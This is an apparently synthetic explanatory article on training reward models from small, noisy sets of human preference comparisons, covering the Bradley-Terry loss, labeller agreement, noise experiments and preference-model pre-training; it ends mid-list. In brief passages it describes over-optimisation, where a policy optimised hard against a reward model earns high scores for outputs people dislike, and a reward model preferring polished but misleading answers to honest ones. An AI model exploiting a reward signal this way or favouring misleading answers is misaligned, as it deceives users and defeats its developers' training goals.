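# Fine-tuning reward models on small sets of human preference data

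## What is a reward model, and why are human preference labels scarce?

A reward model, which some papers call a preference model, is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number predicting how much a person would like the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that helped turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People read a limited number of responses and mark the ones they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict those choices. It can then score many more responses than people have time to read. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text.

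Human preference data consists of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person chose. Picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one, which is a large part of why the field settled on this format. Comparisons are still slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a reward model on a large, cheap dataset first and then adapt it to a small set of human comparisons, the target set, that captures the preferences they care about.

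### From language model to reward model

A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position computes a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. Its output layer turns that vector into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, engineers replace the output layer with a linear layer, or "head", that has a single output. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) did this to a model that could already write summaries, and gave the new head random starting weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

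In the usual implementation, the head reads the hidden state at the last token, so one score covers the whole response. Nathan Lambert writes this out in a dozen lines of code in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course. Only the head is trained from scratch. The layers beneath it come from the language model, which makes small target sets worth trying.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scalar-head reward models from generative ones, which write out a verdict in words, and from implicit ones, which have no separate head. The best-known implicit method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its reward is a multiple of the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of a response to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

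### The Bradley-Terry model

The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength *p* and sets the chance that item A beats item B at *p*<sub>A</sub> / (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>). A network's output can be any real number, positive or negative, so one writes each strength as the exponential of a score *r*. For a prompt *x* the formula becomes

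$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for the weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising, averaged over all comparisons, the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the model scores one response 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of labels will favour the first response. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the label agrees with the model, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if it doesn't. The slope of the loss determines how strongly the example changes the gap between the scores, and its size is 0.27 when the label agrees and 0.73 when it doesn't. A label that contradicts the model therefore has almost three times as strong an effect as one that confirms it.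 This is how training corrects the model, but it is also why mistaken labels do harm in a small set.

Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73%. Since training never compares responses to different prompts, the arbitrary constant added to the scores can vary from prompt to prompt. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that a score of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning across prompts. Stiennon and colleagues set the overall constant by shifting the scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

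The formula also restricts how preferences can fit together. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 88% of the time, but the preferences of a mixed group of people may not follow that pattern. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature, which seems fair.

Comparisons drawn from one ranking hold less information than the same number of comparisons on separate prompts. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of *K* responses yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. When they shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each response appeared in several comparisons. Keeping every comparison from a prompt together in one training step stopped the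 overfitting and raised validation accuracy. Even with independent data, the common practice is to train on each comparison only once.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which developers sample N responses to a prompt, score each one, and keep the highest-scoring response. This doesn't change the language model. If developers then fine-tune the language model on the responses they kept, this is called rejection sampling. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt as the usual range for rejection sampling.

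Reinforcement learning goes further and trains the model that writes the responses, called the policy, to produce text with higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues maximised

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the policy, π<sub>start</sub> is the model it began as, and β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model has only seen a narrow range of text. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised lightly against an early reward model, labellers liked the summaries better. With heavier optimisation the summaries got worse, and in the end the scores ran opposite to people's preferences. The name for this is over-optimisation.

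### Measuring a reward model

The standard measure of a reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training on which the model scores the labeller's chosen response higher. Guessing gets 50%. A model usually can't get a perfect score on human labels because people disagree. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on several older human test sets at 60 to 70%. The meaning of a given accuracy depends heavily on where the labels came from, which differs across three public benchmarks.

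RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and its labels come from several sources. Nearly half the prompts test reasoning and have checkable answers. They pair working code with buggy code, or a reference solution to a mathematics problem with a model's wrong one. Some chat pairs match a strong model's output with a weak model's, and others use answers that an AI judge had rated far apart, with people verifying the pairs afterwards. In the safety pairs, the chosen response refuses a dangerous request or answers a harmless one that contains alarming words. Another section uses older preference data, most of it human comparisons, and counts for half as much as each of the others in the final score.

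In *RM-Bench* (2024), language models, mainly GPT-4o, write both the good and the bad responses. The researchers label each response by how they produced it, without crowd votes. For some safety prompts, an uncensored model writes the harmful answer. The benchmark focuses on style. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each of about 1,330 prompts has three chosen and three rejected responses, written concisely, in detailed plain text, and in detailed text with formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt, and the "hard" ones pair a good answer with a bad one in a more elaborate style.

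Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has separate parts for human votes and checkable answers, and uses no AI judge for its labels. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took 16,038 votes by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. For the checkable part, they sampled 32 responses to each of 2,555 questions in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. They recorded how often the response a reward model scored highest was correct as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32, which directly tests best-of-N.

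High accuracy on one benchmark does not guarantee high accuracy on another. The reward model ArmoRM led the RewardBench table in 2024 with a score of 89.0, yet it picked the correct answer in only 61% of PPE's correctness pairs. Frick and colleagues also trained language models against several reward models and had Arena visitors judge the results. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models. This finding covers only a few strong models from 2024, but it is reason enough to check whose preferences the labels record when interpreting any accuracy figure.

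### Why labels are scarce

The most obvious reason preference labels are scarce is their cost. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a labelling company at about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard much of the early batches. Stiennon and colleagues reported that their training set took thousands of labeller hours, plus the time researchers spent instructing labellers and checking their work. They also found that each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so eight times as many labels would add a little over three points.

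Experts' time is harder to get than crowd workers' time. According to Lambert, buyers have to book weeks ahead for labelling in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding, and they cannot simply move their slot if the project is delayed.

Some preferences are held by few people, which limits how many labels can be collected. PPE includes 16,038 public votes from Chatbot Arena across more than 121 languages, but only 568 concern German prompts and 321 Japanese, compared with 8,842 for English. A dataset for one profession, dialect or individual would be smaller still, since a single person won't label 30,000 comparisons, whatever the budget.

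Labels also go out of date. Developers want comparisons between responses from the model they are now training, or a closely related one, because different models write differently and make different mistakes. Old labels become a little less useful with each new model, and Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. People's preferences also change, which is one reason Frick and colleagues give for drawing their benchmark from a site where they can collect new votes at any time. Little of this data is shared. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and many teams use AI-generated labels instead.

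The amounts that people have worked with vary a great deal:

| Human data | Size | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's validation set for helpful, honest and harmless answers | 221 comparisons | Lambert and colleagues |
| Ratings behind an early reward model for news summaries | 2,500 summaries | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena votes in PPE | 16,038 comparisons | Frick and colleagues |
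| Reward-model training data for InstructGPT | 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 responses to rank | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries, in the test of data size | 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons | Stiennon and colleagues |

Public forums, meanwhile, hold votes on posts and answers by the million, and these cost next to nothing to gather.

### Pre-training, then fine-tuning

Image recognition researchers have long trained models on plentiful data first and scarce data second. They train a network on a large labelled collection, usually ImageNet with its 1.28 million photographs, copy its layers into a new network, and continue training on the small collection. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, applied a version of this method to language. They trained a model to predict the next word on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued on text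 from the target task, and then trained it to classify. With 100 labelled film reviews, it did as well as a model trained from scratch on 1,000. When it also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it did as well as one trained from scratch on 10,000.

The recipe assumes that the features a network learns on the first task are useful for the second. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested this by splitting ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, training an eight-layer network on one half, and reusing its layers for the other. When the reused layers were frozen, the first two transferred almost perfectly, but reusing layers four to seven reduced accuracy, partly because their features had become specific to the old classes. The losses were larger when one half held man-made objects and the other natural ones. Kornblith, Shlens and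 Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that pre-training on ImageNet barely helped on two small datasets that called for fine distinctions. A reward model faces the same risk if its target set depends on a distinction that the cheap data used for the first task never required.

Practitioners also choose how much of the network to change. Yosinski and colleagues note that fine-tuning many parameters on few examples can lead to overfitting, so practitioners with small datasets often freeze the layers copied from the pre-trained network. Howard and Ruder warn that aggressive fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses what it learned in pre-training.

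A linear probe, the most conservative option, is a linear classifier trained on the network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a tool for studying what each layer represents. When a probe is used as a reward head with the Bradley-Terry loss, it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' activations.

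LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a middle option between a probe and full fine-tuning. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) keep each original weight matrix *W* fixed, add a product *BA* of two thin matrices to it, and train only *B* and *A*. *B* starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as it did before. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, the largest size they mention for GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts 151 million numbers and a rank-4 LoRA adjusts about 98,000. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on their language tasks, though none of these tasks involved learning human preferences from comparisons.

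## How much can a few hundred noisy comparisons tell a model?

A linear probe trained on a few hundred comparisons is the simplest version of the problem, and the one that statistical theory covers best. The network turns each response into *d* numbers, its features φ(*x*, *y*), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, *r*(*x*, *y*) = θ · φ(*x*, *y*). Only the weights θ are unknown. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied this case. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true set of weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weights that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on *n* comparisons then satisfy

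$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{true}}\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left-hand side measures the typical error in the gap between the two scores in a training comparison. It is the root-mean-square difference, across all training comparisons, between the gap under the estimated weights and the gap under the true weights. The factor *C* grows with the range of scores the model allows. For a fixed *C*, the error scales with the square root of the ratio of features to comparisons, so halving it with the same features takes four times as many comparisons.

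No method can improve much on this rate. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved tight upper and lower bounds in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) for the case where every item has its own score, as sports teams do. Zhu and colleagues show that, for choosing responses, every method has a worst-case loss of at least order √(*d*/*n*) once *n* is well above *d*. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) cites a lower bound of order *d*/*n* for a different quantity, the reward a policy loses when a fixed parameter limits how far it moves from its starting point. Both expressions are small only when there are many more comparisons than features.

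A target set of 500 comparisons falls far short of that. Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly have 4,096 features per token, and √(4,096/500) is 2.9. With 50,000 comparisons it would be 0.29. *C* is unspecified, so neither number is an error in score points, but the bound is ten times looser for the small set. The bound would be tighter if most of the features didn't matter. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually occupy a small part of the space, and if 20 directions accounted for everything people cared about, the figure for 500 comparisons would be 0.2.

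The bound also covers only comparisons like those in the training set. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which picking the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons there are. A response that rarely appears in the data can get a badly wrong score, and if that score is too high, the response is likely to be picked. Subtracting a margin of uncertainty from the scores of rarely seen responses fixes the problem in this example.

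For rankings, *n* in the theory counts the rankings, not the pairs taken from them. Nine ranked responses give 36 comparisons but only eight independent feature differences, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Zhu and colleagues also show that, with plenty of data, fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient than InstructGPT's method of splitting it into pairs.

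Developers often train the layers beneath the head too. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives bounds for deep networks that balance sampling error against the error from what the network can't represent. The bounds are tighter when the preferences in the data are clear.

### Fitting 500 labels with 4,096 weights

With fewer comparisons than features, a probe can usually fit every label, even the wrong ones. Each comparison gives a difference vector, which is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features. The probe fits the label if its weights give that vector a positive score. With 500 comparisons and 4,096 features, requiring every score to equal 1 gives 500 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. These equations have infinitely many solutions if the vectors are linearly independent, which is typical for comparisons on separate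 prompts. Flipping a label only reverses the sign of its vector, so the equations remain solvable. The probe can therefore fit 500 random labels as perfectly as 500 real preferences, and its training accuracy is no evidence that it has learned anything.

Minimising the loss doesn't single out one of these solutions either. Once the weights fit every label, doubling them doubles every score gap and lowers the loss. A gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, a gap of 2 gives 0.13, and a gap of 10 gives almost zero. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for losses that use graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better": if a model orders every training example correctly, there is no finite optimum without regularisation, which is anything that limits the size of the weights, such as penalising large weights or stopping training early.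 Zhu and colleagues' bound also generally requires a penalty term when the comparisons don't span the feature space.

What the probe learns therefore depends on the features it starts from and on how training limits its weights. A penalty on the squared size of the weights favors features that differ a lot between responses, because a small weight on a large difference moves the score as far as a large weight on a small one. If earlier training has made the difference between helpful and unhelpful answers large, the probe will use it and what it learns will carry over to new comparisons. The probe will fit the labels with accidental features of the 500 pairs if that difference is faint. At least 3,596 of the 4,096 directions have no effect on any training comparison, and the penalty keeps the weights along them at zero.

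Memorisation also happens with more than 500 comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a full 8-billion-parameter model on 8,677 comparisons with labels on a seven-level scale. It predicted the exact level for 60.2% of the training comparisons and for 29.7% of 448 held-out ones.

### How often people agree

So far the labels have come from a simple random process. Real labellers disagree, which is usually measured by the agreement rate, or how often two people labelling the same comparison choose the same response. Two well-known agreement rates come from quite different exercises.

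For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest response or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Crowdworkers mostly relied on their own idea of what these words meant, and Anthropic selected them for the quality of their writing rather than of their labels. Researchers labelled about 320 test comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The sampling error on that figure is about 5 percentage points either way, and the researchers suspected the sample was poor because the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set.

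InstructGPT's labellers were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. They worked from detailed instructions, and researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that they agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 ± 1.3%. Researchers labelling summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time.

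Agreement depends on the instructions as well as the annotators. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of safety preferences, reports that researchers and annotators at first disagreed so often about what made a response harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. They differed over whether a harmless answer also had to be correct, and over how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers blamed overly simple criteria and changed them. Agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. Some apparent noise in a small target set may likewise come from vague instructions.

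### Why the agreement rate is not a ceiling

It is common to treat the agreement rate as the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. That would be right if one of the two people never made mistakes. Suppose instead that every comparison has a correct answer and that both labellers get it wrong at the same rate ε, the flip rate, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

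$$a=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$$

Setting *a* to 0.63 gives ε = 0.245, so each labeller is right 75.5% of the time. A perfect reward model would match a labeller's choice equally often, more than 12 points above the supposed ceiling of 63%. A model that was right on 90% of comparisons, with mistakes independent of the labellers', would score about 70% on the same labels.

| Who agreed | Agreement rate | Each labeller right, under these assumptions |
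|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 75.5% |
| InstructGPT training labellers | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| Researchers labelling summaries | 73% | 83.9% |
| InstructGPT held-out labellers | 77.3% | 86.9% |

The Anthropic figure compares researchers with crowdworkers, so equal error rates are a doubtful assumption. If the researchers were right with probability *p* and the crowdworkers with probability *q*, their agreement rate *a* would satisfy 2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). If the researchers were right 85% of the time, the crowdworkers would be right 69% of the time. If the researchers were never wrong, the crowdworkers would be right 63% of the time, and 63% really would be the ceiling for a model tested on crowdworkers' labels.

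*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves more generally that a model's agreement with imperfect human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy, provided that on the items people get wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. With two responses to choose from, this means the model must be right more than half the time when the labeller is wrong. A reward model trained on the same labellers' choices may not meet that condition. If they all favour confident but mistaken answers, the model will learn to do the same, and its agreement with them will overstate its accuracy.

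Anthropic's reward model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* outscored people on a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the intended response 86% of the time, while another research team had reported a mean human score of 75%. But it made a few mistakes with high confidence, and in each of them it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

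InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, almost the same as those labellers' agreement rate. Under the independent-error assumptions, the labels would allow up to 83.6%, so this match doesn't show that the agreement rate is a ceiling. The models could have fallen short of 83.6% for ordinary reasons, such as too little data.

### What random flips cost

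Random flips weaken the signal in each label. Suppose a proportion *p* of careful labels would favour response A. If a share ε of the labels then flips at random, the proportion favouring A becomes

$$\tilde p=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

The same response is still preferred, but the preference's distance from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The random variation in an average of *n* labels doesn't shrink with that distance and falls only as 1/√*n*, so recovering the same precision takes at least 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. When ε is 0.245, this factor is 3.8, so 500 noisy labels hold no more information than 130 clean ones.

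The factor is a minimum because flips do more damage when the preference is clear. If 90% of careful labels would favour A, flips at this rate reduce the share to 70% and make the labels more variable. Estimating the score gap then takes about nine times as many labels as it would without flips. Losses that correct for noise can remove the bias from flips, but they can't recover the lost information.

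When both labellers err at the same rate, the minimum factor is 1/(2*a* − 1), which is 2.2 for InstructGPT's training labellers and 1.8 for the held-out group. Anthropic's 3.8 is much less certain, because the 5-point sampling error in the agreement rate alone puts it anywhere from 2.7 to 6.5. If the crowdworkers made all the errors and the researchers none, the factor would be almost 15.

A few hundred noisy labels can still answer a simple question, such as whether people prefer the shorter of two answers. Suppose careful labels would favour the shorter one 60% of the time. With 500 clean labels, the result would typically be about 4.5 standard errors from an even split. If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.245, the expected share falls to near 55%, or 2.3 standard errors from even, which is enough to detect the preference but not to measure it well. The same data can't support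 thousands of such estimates at once, which is why the features a reward model already has matter so much.

### Slips, near ties and real differences between people

An agreement rate of 63% can arise in several ways. Every comparison might have a clear winner, but each labeller picks the worse response by mistake 24.5% of the time. Labellers might instead make no mistakes, but every pair is so close that a person picks the slightly better response only 75.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.13 in the Bradley-Terry model. Or 75.5% of people might always want short answers while everyone else always wants long ones. The agreement rate is the same in all three cases, although they call for different action from a developer.

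The calculation above is about slips. More labels average them out if they are independent of the content. Real slips probably aren't fully independent, because a tired labeller may habitually pick the longer answer, and collecting more labels doesn't average out a habit.

The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for near ties. A split vote on two similar responses is accurate evidence that their scores should be close, so counting it as an error would overstate the noise. However, a single label on a near tie is weak evidence of which response is better. Anthropic left out comparisons where crowdworkers chose the weakest available preference, and treated all the others as equally strong. Dropping near ties can make a dataset cleaner, but it also removes examples from which the model could learn when people are indifferent.

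If people really want different things, more labels give a more precise estimate of the average person's preferences, but a reward model with one score per response can't satisfy two groups that prefer different responses. The number of labellers matters as much as the number of labels. While Anthropic was first selecting workers, about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of its data. If a quarter of all people belonged to a minority group, a random sample of 20 would estimate that share only to within about 19 percentage points, however many comparisons each person labelled.

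Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted preferences with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy for the new labellers and 72.4 ± 0.4% for the ones they had trained on. The drop is small, but these labellers were contractors hired through the same channels for the same project, and members of the wider public could easily differ more from one another.

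Researchers in other areas of language processing have already debated how to treat disagreement between annotators. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes an established view that disagreement on subjective tasks is a signal, and cites statistical methods that separate annotators' mistakes from real ambiguity. It also warns that estimates of disagreement from a handful of annotations are biased, which biases any accuracy ceiling based on them. A dataset with only one label per comparison shows no disagreement at all. Collecting several labels per comparison would help, but the same number of labels would then cover fewer comparisons.

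### Noise estimates for public datasets

Few preference datasets have repeated labels, so researchers also try to detect bad labels with software. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five widely used datasets through Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Share flagged |
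|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The estimated noise ratios that Pan and colleagues report are shares of labels flagged as suspicious, and nobody checked the flagged examples against a known right answer. The comparison between datasets is also unreliable, because the method scores responses one at a time. That suits HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which have ratings for individual responses, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses won. A good answer can lose to a better one, and a classifier that sees only the loser may treat its correct label as a mistake. This could account for much of the jump from 6% to 39%.

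The 39% also fits poorly with Anthropic's agreement figure. Two labellers who each erred at that rate would agree only 52% of the time, and agreement near 63% would require researchers who almost never made mistakes. A true flip rate of 39% would mean collecting more than 20 times as many labels as with clean data, compared with 3.8 times at 24.5%. The low figures may be too low, because a classifier that has learned a consistent bias in the labels may not flag the labels it affects.

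### Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

Adding a known amount of noise is a cleaner way to study its effect. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in randomly selected comparisons from four public datasets, each with about 30,000 to 200,000 examples. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and the researchers concluded that performance hardly suffers until 30 to 40% of labels are wrong.

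That conclusion makes the worst results look better than they are. Guessing gets 50%, so a model that kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy may be barely better than chance. If it peaked at 65%, for example, it would be down to 51%. The 78.9% came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF. On the chatbot votes and on UltraFeedback, every model kept at least 92% of its peak accuracy.

Shen and colleagues also found why accuracy held up elsewhere. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but mostly stayed on the right side of it. The formula for random flips gives the same pattern, since a preference of 90% becomes 66% when 30% of the labels flip. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it doesn't reflect the loss of confidence, but a policy trained on the scores would still receive a weaker signal.

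Afsharrad and colleagues tested noise on a smaller scale, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the 8,677 training comparisons of HelpSteer2. The labels have seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". To add random noise, they replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn uniformly at random. If the original label was not a tie, three of the seven possible draws reverse the preference, one turns it into a tie, and three keep its direction. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of the preferences.

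| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

At 25% noise, the RM-Bench score matched the clean baseline but the RewardBench score fell by almost four points, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe the result as matching the baseline. The results have no error bars, so it is hard to know how reliable such differences are. In a second test, the researchers moved labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses one. RewardBench accuracy was 0.808 when they moved 75% of the labels and 0.846, slightly above the clean score, when they moved all of them. More noise shouldn't help, so scores probably vary by a few points between runs. The fall from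 0.843 to 0.757 with half the labels random is larger than that.

Both experiments used far more than 500 comparisons, and their results may not hold for so few. Flipping 30% of labels multiplies the number needed by at least 6.25, so 100,000 labels hold at most as much information as 16,000 unflipped ones. Shen and colleagues found that on RewardBench a subset of about 10,000 was often as good as the whole dataset. Losing five-sixths of the information does little harm when most of it was surplus. On Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, it would lower accuracy by about three points. With 500 labels, the same flips leave the equivalent of at most 80 unflipped ones.

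Overfitting makes wrong labels more harmful. In a large dataset, each wrong label is offset by many right ones on similar comparisons, and a single pass of training mostly averages out the errors. But a model with 4,096 adjustable weights and only 500 labels can fit all of them, including the wrong ones. Strong regularisation prevents this, but it also limits how far training can change the model's original rankings. A test at this scale would involve training on many random draws of 500 labels, with several flip rates, and reporting the spread of results as well as the average.

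### How precise is a small test set?

Developers with a few hundred labels must reserve some for testing, and a small test set gives an imprecise estimate of the model's accuracy. If a model picks the labelled winner with probability *p*, the standard error of its measured accuracy on *n* independent comparisons is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin of error is about twice that.

| Test comparisons | Margin at 70% accuracy |
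|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.0 points |
| 200 | ± 6.4 points |
| 500 | ± 4.0 points |
| 2,000 | ± 2.0 points |

A measured accuracy of 70% on 200 comparisons is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 76%. This range is too narrow if several comparisons share a prompt or a labeller, because those comparisons are not independent. It also doesn't include variation from the training sample, since a different set of 300 training labels would have produced a different model.

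Comparing two models on the same test set is somewhat easier, because only the comparisons on which they disagree matter. Suppose they disagree on 40 out of 200, and the new model is right on 24 of those and the old one on the other 16. The new model is four points ahead, but 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. Label noise also shrinks the measured difference. With ε at 0.245, a model that is truly ten points more accurate will look only about five points better.

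Cross-validation, which Ouyang and colleagues used with their five groups of labellers, lets developers make fuller use of scarce labels. They divide the labels into five parts, train five models that each leave out a different part, and test each model on the part it didn't see. All 500 labels are then used for testing, which reduces the margin of error from about 6 points to about 4. The true margin is somewhat wider because the five models share most of their training data.

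## Does training first on public votes and edits save human labels?

A few hundred comparisons can't teach a reward model much unless the network already has features that track what people like. Training on votes from public forums is an inexpensive way to build those features. Visitors to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, vote answers up and down, and any two answers to the same question with different vote totals form a comparison. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a separate training stage that uses such comparisons, called preference model pre-training.

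The network first learns to predict text, as any language model does. It then trains on millions of public comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and finally on the target set. Askell and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, tried this with seven models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their public comparisons came from three places:

| Source | Training comparisons | Which text counts as better |
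|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher score for votes and acceptance |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The section as it stood after an editor undid suspected vandalism |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |

The main pre-training set mixed all three, so Stack Exchange supplied about 70% of it. To score a Stack Exchange answer, the researchers took log<sub>2</sub>(1 + upvotes), rounded it to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. Answers with 3 and 4 upvotes both score 2, so they can't form a comparison, while an answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and counts as better than either. The logarithm keeps a few extra votes on an already popular answer from counting as a preference. On Reddit, the researchers used about 50 forums they considered high-quality. They left out one where users rule on who behaved badly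 in a quarrel, because it overlapped with one of their target sets.

### Gains with 500 and 5,000 comparisons

Askell and colleagues fine-tuned on seven target sets, but only one, the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, records which of two outputs people preferred. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short description, and a language model wrote the wrong answers. The other five sets come from a benchmark called Ethics. Four of them require a verdict, such as whether an action is morally acceptable or whether a character shows a certain trait, and the fifth requires judging which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.

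With 500 target comparisons, pre-training on the mixture clearly raised average accuracy across the seven sets for models with more than about 1 billion parameters. Smaller models showed no apparent benefit. The larger models still gained with 5,000 comparisons, but less than with 500. The 52-billion-parameter model's accuracy improved on most of the individual sets, mainly when it had fewer than about 10,000 comparisons to learn from.

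This average is only a rough guide to the benefit on preference labels. On three of the Ethics sets, a modest improvement can look large because a model gets credit only if it answers every item in a group correctly. If its accuracy on single items rises from 80% to 85% and its errors are independent, its accuracy on groups of four rises from 41% to 52%. In a separate test on the summaries, though, models pre-trained on Reddit did learn more from the same number of labels.

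### The GOOD/BAD conversion

Askell and colleagues did not train directly on "answer A beat answer B", which they call the ranked form. They converted each comparison into a binary form by writing a label in front of the text:

1. Make two copies of the winning answer A, one starting with GOOD and one with BAD. The GOOD copy should get the higher score.
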